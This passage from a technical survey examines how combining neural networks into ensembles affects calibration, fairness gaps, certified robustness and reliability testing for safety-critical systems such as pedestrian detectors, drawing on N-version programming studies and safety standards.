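where $p_m$ is network $m$'s probability for one of the two labels. If all the networks are calibrated, the first sum is zero. What remains is negative unless the networks are identical, and the more they differ, the more underconfident their average is.

The effect was large on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in a hundred categories.

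| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks as trained | 70.8% | 0.098 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 0.059 |
| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 0.021 |
| Their ensemble | 78.4% | 0.132 |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 |

Averaging lowers confidence, which improved the calibration of the untreated networks because they were overconfident. Once the networks were calibrated, the same drop in confidence made the ensemble's calibration error about six times theirs. A typical calibrated network would pass a test that required a calibration error below 0.05, but the ensemble would fail it.

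Adding members to an ensemble can increase its calibration error. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, plus extra pictures made by blending two together, a method that tends to make networks underconfident. The calibration error was 0.073 for one network, 0.124 for an ensemble of four and 0.139 for an ensemble of fifteen.

Statisticians who combine forecasts found this problem earlier. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a 2004 proof that mixing two different calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity always gives an uncalibrated one. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that mixing can help if the individual forecasts are overconfident. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, still describes the effect as surprising. Its ensembles were well calibrated, but less so than almost all of their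 members.

A weaker kind of calibration does carry over from the networks to the ensemble. Suppose each network's average probability for "pedestrian" over the whole test set equals the share of pictures that show a pedestrian, and likewise for every other label. Wu and Gales showed that the ensemble then has this property too, since the average of several equal numbers is the same number. A maker can use it to estimate how many pictures in a large set show a pedestrian, but not to decide whether to trust the label of a single picture.

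The proof does not apply when logits are averaged, because the ensemble can then be more confident than any of its members, as in the road example. This may partly explain why Burenko and Vetrov found their logit-averaging ensembles better calibrated on an ImageNet task than the individual networks in them.

Voting doesn't produce class probabilities, so the members' calibration can't carry over directly. The builder could use the winning label's share of the votes as a confidence score. That share is 1 whenever the networks all agree, which is overconfident unless they are always right when they agree.

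### What this does to a rejection threshold

Suppose a car acts on a label only if the label's confidence is at least 0.80, and otherwise slows down. Given an image of a pedestrian, three networks assign the right label confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.52. The average is 0.79, so the car slows down, although it would have acted on the label if it had used either of the first two networks alone.

An underconfident ensemble rejects more answers than the threshold was meant to. The answers it accepts are more reliable than their confidence indicates, but excessive caution can still cause problems. A car that brakes without a visible reason may be hit from behind, and a hospital that sends uncertain scans to a radiologist may send too many. If the maker also requires the system to reject no more than 5% of pictures, every network might meet that requirement while the ensemble does not.

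The obvious correction is to rescale the ensemble's average with one temperature, as in the last row of the table. With two labels, this never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence, so a new threshold would have the same effect on what the car rejects. Either way, the builder has to choose the temperature or threshold using the ensemble's outputs. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, found that calibrating each of four CIFAR-10 networks separately improved the networks but made the ensemble's calibration worse. They also found that choosing a training setting by the ensemble's results instead of a single network's reduced the ensemble's calibration error from 0.009 to 0.006 with almost no change in accuracy, so the benefit can be small.

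Roschewitz and colleagues recommend calibrating the networks before averaging them. They found this consistently better on pictures from other sources, but calibrating after averaging was better on familiar data for five of their datasets. This is probably because networks become overconfident on unfamiliar pictures, so an ensemble that is underconfident on familiar pictures has about the right confidence on unfamiliar ones. Correcting the underconfidence on familiar pictures can therefore leave the ensemble overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

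*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) explains why one temperature can't serve both purposes. If two networks each give two labels a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 for each label. The average is the same if each network is certain of a different label. The picture may be ambiguous in the first case and unlike anything in the training data in the second, but a temperature applied to the average treats them identically. The paper's method uses one constant to rescale each network's logits and another to scale the differences between networks, which has the most effect where the networks disagree. It reduced cross-entropy by up to 15% compared with earlier methods, but only on text classification, so its value for images is unproven. A car maker who doesn't want to depend on it would need to check the rejection threshold on unfamiliar pictures as well as familiar ones.

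### A limit on differences between groups

A maker may also require that a detector work about equally well for different groups of people. It is easy to construct an ensemble that fails this test even though every member passes. Kuncheva's three classifiers each label six of ten objects correctly. Suppose they are used on two groups of ten people, and their errors are arranged in the best way for the vote in one group and the worst way in the other. Every classifier is then right on six people in each group, but the vote is right on nine people in the first group and four in the second. Averaging gives the same result if there are two labels and the classifiers are all equally confident.

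Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in practice in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*. They trained 1,000 networks of five designs to answer yes-or-no questions about faces (such as whether someone is 40 or older) and chest X-rays, and averaged their predictions in ensembles of ten. They trained the face networks on one collection, FairFace, and tested them on both FairFace and another collection, UTKFace. The table compares the average network with the ensemble for one of the designs. It includes two gaps between groups, in percentage points. One gap is the difference in how often people get a positive answer. The other is the same difference among only the people who should get a positive answer.

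| Test and groups | Accuracy | Gap in positive answers | Gap in correct positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age on FairFace, men and women | 79.4% → 81.6% | 17.3 → 19.4 | 15.3 → 17.1 |
| Age on UTKFace, men and women | 78.2% → 79.6% | 29.6 → 31.3 | 24.0 → 25.5 |
| Gender on FairFace, younger and older | 89.9% → 91.3% | 14.2 → 14.2 | 11.4 → 10.7 |
| Healthy chest X-rays, younger and older | 78.3% → 78.6% | 13.8 → 13.9 | 17.4 → 18.2 |

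The X-ray accuracies give healthy and unhealthy patients equal weight. If the age test on FairFace allowed a gap of at most 16 points in correct positives, the average network would pass and the ensemble would fail. The changes are modest compared with the existing gaps, and one gap in the third row shrinks. Most of the significant changes occurred where single networks already had sizable gaps between the groups, and adding the second network produced the largest single change.

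Accuracy rose for both groups on all 15 combinations of task and group examined, but the gaps widened because one group gained more. In the age test on FairFace, adding networks raised the share of correct positives among men and left it unchanged among women, while false positives fell for both. A maker who set a minimum accuracy for each group, instead of a maximum gap, would have seen no new failures in this study. But the combining rules don't guarantee this, because an ensemble's worst-case error rates also apply within each group.

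Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to diversity, which they measure, as Abe and colleagues did, by the difference between the ensemble's loss and the average loss of its members. Averaging helps little on a group if the networks already agree about it. To test this explanation, they built an artificial task of telling T-shirts from shirts, in which each input contained two pictures. One group got the same picture twice, and the other got two different pictures of the same kind of garment, so the networks could more easily rely on different evidence. The ensemble raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but it also widened the gap between the groups in correct positives from 8.0 to 13.3 points. In a second version, they replaced the extra picture with noise and then gradually restored it. The ensemble barely changed the gap when both groups got pure noise, but widened it by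 5.5 points when the picture was fully restored. These results are good evidence that differences in diversity can cause the effect, though real groups differ in many other ways.

The proposed remedy leaves the networks unchanged but replaces the ensemble's 0.5 probability threshold for a yes answer with a separate threshold for each group, chosen on validation data to meet a target gap. On the FairFace age test, this brought both gaps back to roughly the level of the single networks, at 17.6 and 15.7 points, and accuracy was 81.8%, slightly higher than before. The method suits these ensembles because they were better calibrated than their overconfident members, so moving a threshold had a clear effect.

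The remedy worked less well on new data. In the gender test, thresholds chosen to give a gap of 5 points in positive answers gave 5.5 on FairFace but 11.7 on UTKFace. The remedy also requires each person's group as an input, which a pedestrian detector would have to infer from the picture. Like logit adjustment, a threshold other than 0.5 can reverse an answer on which all the networks agree, so the ensemble can fail on a picture that every network passes.

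In an earlier study, *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023), Ko, D'souza and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion, that averaging helps most where single networks do worst. They combined 20 networks of the same design and tracked accuracy on the ten categories that a single network classified worst and the ten it classified best. For VGG16 networks on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 57.3% on the worst ten and from 91.5% to 92.9% on the best ten. Overall accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst ten kept improving well beyond that.

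Some of this gain may not be real. If the researchers ranked the categories on the same pictures they used to measure the improvement, a category could be among the worst ten partly because one network happened to do badly on it, and almost any other network would then do better. Their test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, avoids this problem because they chose the group in advance. The task was to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people were men. Averaging raised overall accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0%. It more than doubled accuracy on blond men, from 9.4% to 21.8%, but the ensemble still got nearly four in five of them wrong.

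The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ko and colleagues measured accuracy, mostly for groups of categories, while Schweighofer and colleagues measured gaps between groups of people. Both attribute the gains to disagreement between the networks. In Ko's study, the networks disagreed most about the categories they handled badly, so averaging narrowed the differences between categories. On some of Schweighofer's face tasks, the networks disagreed more about the group that was already better off, so averaging widened the gap. A maker can't tell from the networks' separate scores which will happen, and has to measure the gap on the ensemble.

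The table lists which passes carry over from the base networks to an ensemble that uses the plain combining rules.

| What every base network passed | Plurality vote | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Right label on a given picture | carries over | carries over |
| Any label from a safe set | carries over | does not, unless the ensemble adds up the safe labels' probabilities first |
| Error rate of at most 1%, with five networks | does not, could reach 1.67% | does not, could reach 5% |
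| Average cross-entropy below a limit | does not apply, since a vote has no probabilities | carries over |
| Calibrated confidence | does not, since a vote discards confidence | does not, underconfident if accuracy holds up |
| Difference between groups below a limit | does not | does not |

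## When robustness guarantees survive combination

A network that labels a picture of a pedestrian correctly may mislabel a slightly different one. Dirt on the lens or a change in the light can produce such a picture, and an attacker can choose the pixel changes most likely to fool the network. For some networks, it is possible to prove that no small change to a given picture will alter the label. Whether such proofs hold for an ensemble depends on how it combines its networks.

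### Local robustness, certificates and soundness

A classifier $F$ is locally robust at a picture $x$ if it returns the same label for every picture within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\|x' - x\| \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x)$$

Researchers usually measure the distance by either the largest change to any pixel value or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a limit of 0.1 on the largest change lets every pixel move by up to a tenth of that range.

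A certifier tries to prove local robustness mathematically, because there are far too many altered pictures to test each one. It issues a certificate if it can prove that the label stays the same for all of them. A certifier is sound if it certifies a network only at pictures where the network is locally robust. A sound certifier may still fail to certify a locally robust network, because many certifiers save computation by overestimating how much the outputs can change.

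A certified label can still be wrong, so studies report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures on which a classifier is both right and certified.

### Agreement and disagreement among certified networks

If every base network is certified to return "pedestrian" for all pictures within distance $\varepsilon$ of a given picture, an ensemble that takes a vote or an average will also return "pedestrian" for all of them. If the certified distances differ, the guarantee holds up to the smallest one.

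Voting and averaging behave differently when certified networks disagree. Suppose that in the earlier road example, networks 1 and 3 are certified to keep the label "cyclist" under small changes to the picture, and network 2 is certified to keep "pedestrian". The vote then stays at "cyclist" under any such change. The average can still change, because it depends on the networks' probabilities and the certificates guarantee only their labels. If a small change raised the probability of "cyclist" to 0.90 in networks 1 and 3, the average would switch from "clear road" to "cyclist" even though every network kept its label.

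The guarantee also weakens if only some networks are certified. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) points out that a majority vote is safe if more than half of the networks are certified for the same label. With averaging, a single uncertified network removes the guarantee, because it may be confident enough on a nearby picture to outweigh the others.

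Some certificates contain more information than a label and a distance. *Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) studied certificates based on the gap between a network's two highest probabilities. If no probability can change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the label can't change within a distance of the gap divided by $2L$, where the 2 accounts for the highest probability falling while the second rises. The following invented examples use two networks with the same $L$.

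| Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Gap in each network | Gap in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| (0.60, 0.40, 0) | (0.40, 0.60, 0) | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | 0.20 | 0 |

In the first row, the networks agree on the label but have different second choices, so averaging makes the certified distance two and a half times as long. In the second row, they disagree on the label, and the average has no certified distance. Petrov and colleagues proved that if all the networks agree and have the same $L$, the ensemble's certified distance is at least as long as the shortest certified distance among the individual networks.

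They also found a limit on the improvement. If the largest gap in any network is $r$ and there are $K$ labels, the ensemble's gap is at most

$$r + \frac{1-r}{2} - \frac{1-r}{2(K-1)}$$

With ten labels, averaging can raise a largest gap of 0.10 to 0.50, but one of 0.90 only to about 0.94. Averaging can therefore add little robustness to networks that are already robust.

In tests on three ensembles for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, each ensemble's average certified distance was shorter than a single network's. The ensemble's certified distance was shorter than that of every member on 3.3% to 4.1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 10.2% of the ImageNet pictures. It was longer than that of every member on 1.4% of the ImageNet pictures and none of the CIFAR-10 ones. These distances are the ones that can be proved from the gaps, and the ensembles may be robust over longer distances.

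### Why a cascade's certificates can be false

A cascade runs its networks in a fixed order and returns the label of the first one certified on the picture, or the last network's label if none is certified. Builders have treated the cascade as certified whenever any of its networks is, which makes certified accuracy look higher. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that this rule is unsound, even if every network's certifier is sound.

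Their counterexample needs only two networks and two pictures that are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The labels here are added for illustration.

| | First picture | Nearby picture |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | clear road, not certified | clear road, certified |
| Network 2 | pedestrian, certified | pedestrian, not certified |
| Cascade | pedestrian, "certified" | clear road, "certified" |

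On the first picture, network 1 is not certified, so the cascade moves on to network 2 and returns its label, "pedestrian". On the nearby picture, network 1 is certified, so the cascade returns network 1's label, "clear road". Each network gives the same label to both pictures, as its certificate guarantees. But the cascade takes its label from a different network for each picture, so its label changes and both of its certificates are false.

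To see how often this happens, Mangal and colleagues ran an attack called CasA on cascades that other researchers had trained and published. The table shows five of their 15 settings. MNIST is a benchmark of handwritten digits, and the last column is the share of all test pictures that the cascade still classified correctly under attack.

| Test and size of change | Best single network: certified accuracy | Cascade: supposed certified accuracy | Supposedly certified pictures with a counterexample | Cascade: accuracy under attack |
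|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 95.5% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 56.2% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 52.7% | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 20.6% | 28.3% | 16.0% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 in total | 50.3% | 58.7% | 2.7% | 57.2% |

The first row shows the paper's most striking result. Accuracy fell to 11%, although the cascade's certified accuracy was supposedly 96.3% (the abstract gives 97%). A single network from the same cascade had a valid certified accuracy of 95.5%, so the builder would have done far better to use that network alone.

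The results on CIFAR-10 are much milder. The paper's introduction says that the cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the best network's certified accuracy, but its results show this in only seven of the 15 settings, all on MNIST. In every CIFAR-10 setting, the cascade's figure was higher. This does not show that the cascade was more robust, because a stronger attack might find more counterexamples, while the single network's certified accuracy is proved.

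Combining certificates is safe if they all apply to the same network. If two sound certifiers prove different distances for one network, the longer distance holds. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) combines several certification methods in this way, with almost no extra computation because the methods reuse the same runs of the network.

### A sound rule for voting

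Mangal and colleagues also give a voting rule that is sound. The label with the most votes wins, as in any plurality vote, but the ensemble counts as certified only under a stricter condition. Let $c_k$ be the number of networks certified for the winning label $k$, $c_j$ the number certified for another label $j$, and $u$ the number of uncertified networks, whatever their labels. The condition is

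$$c_k > u + c_j \quad \text{for every other label } j$$

On any picture within $\varepsilon$, the $c_k$ certified networks still vote for $k$. Label $j$ keeps its $c_j$ certified votes and can gain at most the $u$ uncertified ones, so it can't win if $c_j + u < c_k$. The count $u$ includes uncertified votes for $k$, since those might switch to $j$. The proof also works for weighted votes, with sums of the networks' weights in place of the counts.

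This rule can certify an ensemble even if fewer than half of its networks are certified for the winner. Suppose three of seven networks are certified for "pedestrian", one each for "cyclist", "car" and "road sign", and one is uncertified. No rival can get more than two votes, so "pedestrian" is guaranteed to win with three.

Voting can raise certified accuracy. In an example with three networks and 100 pictures, each network is right and certified on 50 of the pictures.

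| Pictures | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Vote certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | certified | no | certified | yes |
| 26–50 | certified | certified | no | yes |
| 51–75 | no | certified | certified | yes |
| 76–100 | no | no | no | no |

Two of the three networks are certified on each of the first 75 pictures, so the ensemble's certified accuracy is 75%. This is the most that three such networks can achieve, because they have 150 certificates between them and the rule needs two for each picture. The ensemble's certified accuracy could also fall to 25%, if all three networks are certified on the same 25 pictures and exactly one is certified on each of the other 75.

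Real networks haven't reproduced the gain so far. When Mangal and colleagues applied the rule to the networks from the published cascades, certified accuracy with equal votes fell sharply, in one case from 95.5% for the best network to 0.01%. The later networks in those cascades had trained only on pictures that the earlier ones could not certify, so the networks' certificates hardly overlapped. Choosing the weights to maximise certified accuracy usually gave almost all the weight to one network.

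Voting among three networks trained on the full data from different random starts still never beat the best single network on certified accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 test, an equal vote raised ordinary accuracy from 54% to 57% but lowered certified accuracy from 46% to 37%. Someone choosing by ordinary accuracy alone would have picked the ensemble and lost about a fifth of the certified accuracy.

The base networks' certificates can be more useful against tampering with the training labels. In a partition aggregation ensemble, each network trains on a separate part of the data, so a false label affects only one vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the networks' certificates to calculate the smallest attack that could change enough votes to alter the ensemble's prediction. The calculation time grows at most with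 the square of the number of networks. A change to the input image is harder to guard against because it reaches every network.

### Certifying the average as one network

A builder can also certify an averaging ensemble as one large network. Jonas and Evans did this on MNIST, allowing changes of 0.1 per pixel. They trained five networks, each to be robust on only two of the ten digits. Certifying a majority vote from the networks' separate certificates required three certified networks on the same picture, so almost no pictures were certified that way. Certifying the average as one network gave a certified accuracy of 85.3%, compared with 72.7% for a single network trained to be robust on all the digits. An ensemble of ten networks, one for each digit, reached 85.6%.

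The larger the network, the harder it is to certify in this way, and these networks were tiny. Randomised smoothing works for much larger ones. It runs a classifier on many copies of the picture with random noise added, and returns the most frequent label. If that label has a probability $p$ above one half under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, it can't change within a total distance of

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

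where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the distance is about 1.16. Because $p$ has to be estimated from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically 0.1%.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, averaged three networks and then smoothed the result. They also tried training the networks together with two extra terms in the training loss. One makes it harder for the same pixel change to fool two networks, and the other widens the gap between the right label and the runner-up. The table shows certified accuracy at different distances, where a distance of 0 means no change to the picture.

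| | CIFAR-10, 0 | CIFAR-10, 1.5 | ImageNet, 0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 68.9% | 21.9% | 54.6% | 20.4% |
| Average of three | 71.8% | 24.2% | 55.2% | 22.0% |
| Average of three, trained together | 72.6% | 30.3% | 49.8% | 23.2% |

Plain averaging helped only a little. Training the networks together gave a clear gain on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about five points, for a gain of about one point at the longest distance.

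These ensembles did better than those of Petrov and colleagues, who smoothed each network before averaging. The order of smoothing and combining also affects which guarantees carry over. Suppose there are two labels and three networks, each right on six of ten noisy copies of a picture. If each network is smoothed separately, all three return the right label, and so does any vote or average of them. But if their errors fall in the worst of Kuncheva's arrangements, a vote on each noisy copy is right on only four of the ten, and smoothing that vote gives the wrong label. A builder who smooths last therefore can't reuse the networks' separate certificates and has to certify the finished ensemble.

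More recent results also show the largest gains at longer distances. In one set of tests in *CEAR* (2026), a single smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 39% at a distance of 1.5, and a majority-vote ensemble reached 56%. At a distance of 0.75, the ensemble was slightly worse, at 83% compared with the single network's 86%. The geometric mean of the probabilities, which amounts to averaging logits, was the best combining rule when the networks' predictions were stable, but a weighted combination did relatively better as the predictions became less certain.

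Running a smoothed ensemble in a moving car takes a lot of computation, because every network has to process many noisy copies of each picture. The certified distances are also small. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a total change of 1.5 spread evenly over all the colour values moves each by less than 3% of its range. A pedestrian who takes one step between two frames changes the picture by much more than that, so the certificate for the first frame doesn't cover the second.

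### Searching for simultaneous errors

A vote of three networks can be robust even if none of its members is, as long as no single change to the picture fools two of them at once. Certifying each network separately can't show this. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) checks it by joining two networks into one larger network with a single input and both sets of outputs. A program called a verifier then either finds a picture within $\varepsilon$ of the original that both networks mislabel or proves that none exists.

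Running the verifier on each network separately would not be enough to tell whether the networks can be wrong simultaneously, because it might find an error for each network but on different altered pictures. If the verifier proves for every pair in an ensemble of three or more that no simultaneous error exists, then at most one network can be wrong on any picture within $\varepsilon$, so a plurality vote is correct on all of those pictures. The same proof doesn't guarantee that averaging the networks' outputs gives the correct answer.

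Amir and colleagues used the method to choose ensemble members. They trained ten MNIST networks with almost identical accuracies, between 96.3% and 96.6%, and split them into two ensembles of five. In the first ensemble, two networks were especially likely to make errors at the same time as the others. Replacing either one with a network from the second ensemble made the first ensemble more robust on 200 randomly chosen test images, while ordinary accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The two networks could not have been identified from their individual accuracies.

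Computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the joined network. Checking a pair of networks usually took a few seconds, and only about 1% of these checks ran out of time. With all five networks together, 35% of the checks were still unfinished after 24 hours. Each network had only 30 hidden neurons and about 24,000 weights, roughly a thousandth as many weights as a ResNet-50.

Attacks that search for errors by following the network's gradients are much faster than the verifier, but they miss many errors. In 108,000 checks on pairs of networks, the verifier found 49,978 cases in which one small change fools both networks, while the strongest of three such attacks found 27,703. A car maker who relied on that attack would have missed 45% of the known cases.

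## Testing and deploying ensembles in safety-critical systems

Engineers relied on redundancy long before they had neural networks. An aircraft may carry three copies of a sensor so that two working ones can outvote a broken one. N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, applies the idea to software. Several teams independently write a program from the same specification, every program runs on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer.

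Identical copies of a program would all make the same mistakes, so the method depends on different programs failing on different inputs. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that, for this reason, some supporters argued each program could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

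### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a rigorous test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests.

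But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, which did not come from the specification. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line.

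Voting can still help. No more than eight programs failed on any test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on all million tests. But few makers can afford 27 programs, and one who multiplies the failure rates of three programs may expect far fewer failures than the system will have. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them.

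A recent repetition supports their result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Programs in different languages, written by different companies' AI models, often failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote of three, and 68% of all groups of three never failed. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, probably because many programs made the mistake of using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

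Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from the faults in the original 27 programs that small changes in working conditions are unlikely to remove such shared mistakes. Neural networks also tend to fail on the same images, even when their designs are very different.

### When correct programs can't agree

A vote can also fail when every program is correct, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so two correct programs that calculate the same quantity in different ways may get slightly different results. If the quantity is very close to a limit, one program may put it just above the limit and the other just below. Nothing can guarantee that programs which make such comparisons will agree.

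Suppose a car is 20 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 10 metres per second. The specification requires the car to carry on if the obstacle is more than 20 metres away. Otherwise, the car should brake if its speed is above 10 metres per second, and sound a warning if it is not.

| | Distance | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 19.999 | 10.001 | brake |
| Program 2 | 19.999 | 9.999 | warn |
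| Program 3 | 20.001 | 10.001 | carry on |

No program has a fault, yet there is no majority.

For every picture, an ensemble of networks compares the average probabilities of different labels and compares its confidence with a threshold. The same networks can produce slightly different probabilities on the training computer and on the chip in the car. A picture with a confidence very close to a threshold of 0.80 may therefore pass in the laboratory and fail on the road. A builder can treat every result within a small margin of a tie or the threshold as uncertain, but a picture at the edge of that margin may then count as uncertain on one machine and not on the other.

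### Four levels of diversity

In *Combining diverse neural nets*, Sharkey and Sharkey (1997) applied these ideas from software engineering to neural networks. They sorted ensembles into four levels by how the members' errors overlap on a test set.

| Level | What happens on the test set | Networks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No two networks are wrong on the same picture | at least 3 |
| 2 | Some are wrong together, but the right ones always outnumber them | at least 5 |
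| 3 | The majority is sometimes wrong, but some network is always right | |
| 4 | On some pictures, every network is wrong | |

At levels 1 and 2, a majority vote is right on the whole test set. At level 3, at least one network is right on every picture, so a combining rule other than majority vote might still find the right answer. Removing networks can sometimes move an ensemble from level 2 or 3 to a better level, but not from level 4, because the remaining networks are still all wrong on the same pictures.

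The levels fit voting better than averaging, because an averaged ensemble at level 1 can be wrong if the one mistaken network is much more confident than the others. The levels are also too coarse for large test sets. A single common error puts an ensemble at level 4, and that error may be only a mistake in the official label. The six networks in the MRI study were at level 4 because of 52 scans. A maker can learn much more from a count of common, shared and unique errors.

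### What the rules require

Safety rules for cars and aircraft allow redundancy, but a maker can't assume that redundant components fail independently. The main standard for faults in vehicle electronics is ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018). Part 9 lets a maker split a demanding safety requirement between redundant components and develop each to a lower level, but only if the components are sufficiently independent. The maker has to analyse dependent failures, including those with a common cause.

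A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign may have no fault in this sense, because it is working as designed. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that come from a system's limitations rather than from faults. Some papers on ensembles, such as Filipiuk and Singh's *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety*, cite the preliminary version from 2019, which the full standard replaced in 2022. In December 2024, ISO added a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

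The aviation software standard DO-178C (2011) treats differently written versions of a program as extra protection on top of normal verification, because the amount of protection they add usually can't be measured. The standard was written for conventional programs, and the EU's aviation safety agency did not propose detailed specifications for machine learning until November 2025.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. It doesn't require redundancy or set a test for dependent failures. The article covers much medical software. It doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but future rules under those laws must take it into account. The original start dates for high-risk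 systems were August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so makers need to check which date applies to their product.

Only a count of errors on test pictures shows whether the networks in an ensemble make different errors. A maker can't show independence just by pointing out that separate teams built the networks or that their architectures differ. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, in *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, warn against confusing independent development with diverse design. They combined 14 networks in every possible group of three and found that mixing architectures typically didn't make an ensemble more resilient to corrupted pictures. Filipiuk and Singh found a benefit when they averaged pairs of networks. Their best pairs combined a convolutional network with a vision transformer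 of similar accuracy. Rosales and colleagues may have got a different result because some of their networks were probably much weaker than others.

### How many pictures a test needs

A maker should test the exact combination that will run in the product, with its final weights, temperature, tie-breaking rule and thresholds. Changing any of these can change the ensemble's label even if every network stays the same.

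The number of test pictures limits what a perfect score can prove. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors on $n$ independent pictures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 30,000 pictures and no errors, the maker can claim an error rate below about 1 in 10,000. The maker needs more pictures to support the same claim if the ensemble makes a few errors.

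| Errors found | Pictures needed to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |

The calculation is valid only if the pictures are a random sample of what the car will meet. Thirty thousand frames from ten drives are not a random sample, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The limit for any one condition depends only on the pictures of that condition. If 600 of the 30,000 pictures show night scenes, a perfect score on those 600 supports a night-time error rate below about 1 in 200.

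A camera that delivers ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so even at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the ensemble could make three or four errors an hour. Most of these errors might last for a single frame and do no harm, but the test on separate pictures can't establish that, so the maker also has to test the whole system on video.

Testing alone cannot demonstrate much lower failure rates. Airliner designers usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours, and by the same formula a test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reject testing each part separately and multiplying the failure rates, because no experiment can confirm that the parts fail independently at such low rates.

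### Reusing the networks' saved outputs

The maker can score an ensemble using its networks' saved probabilities on the old pictures, without needing a new set. For five networks, 43 types of road sign and 30,000 pictures, the probabilities take up about 26 megabytes. The maker should then run a sample of the pictures through the ensemble on the car's own hardware to check that the labels match.

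The saved outputs also make it easy to try many combinations. Ten networks can form 252 ensembles of five. If the maker scores all of them and picks one that made no errors, its perfect score may be partly luck. A simple correction divides the 5% risk among the 252 candidates, and the chosen ensemble then needs about 85,000 pictures without an error to support the same claim. The final test can be smaller if the maker chooses the ensemble on one set of pictures and tests only that ensemble on 30,000 new ones.

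Developers usually have many unlabelled images. Some early supporters of N-version programming proposed testing two programs on huge numbers of inputs and treating every matching answer as correct. Such a test would miss any mistake the two programs share. The risk is greater when there are few possible answers. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) analysed this case in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* by separating agreement from correctness. With only two labels, two networks that are both wrong about an image always agree. Unlabelled images are still useful for finding cases where networks disagree, which people can then label and study.

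### Replacing one member

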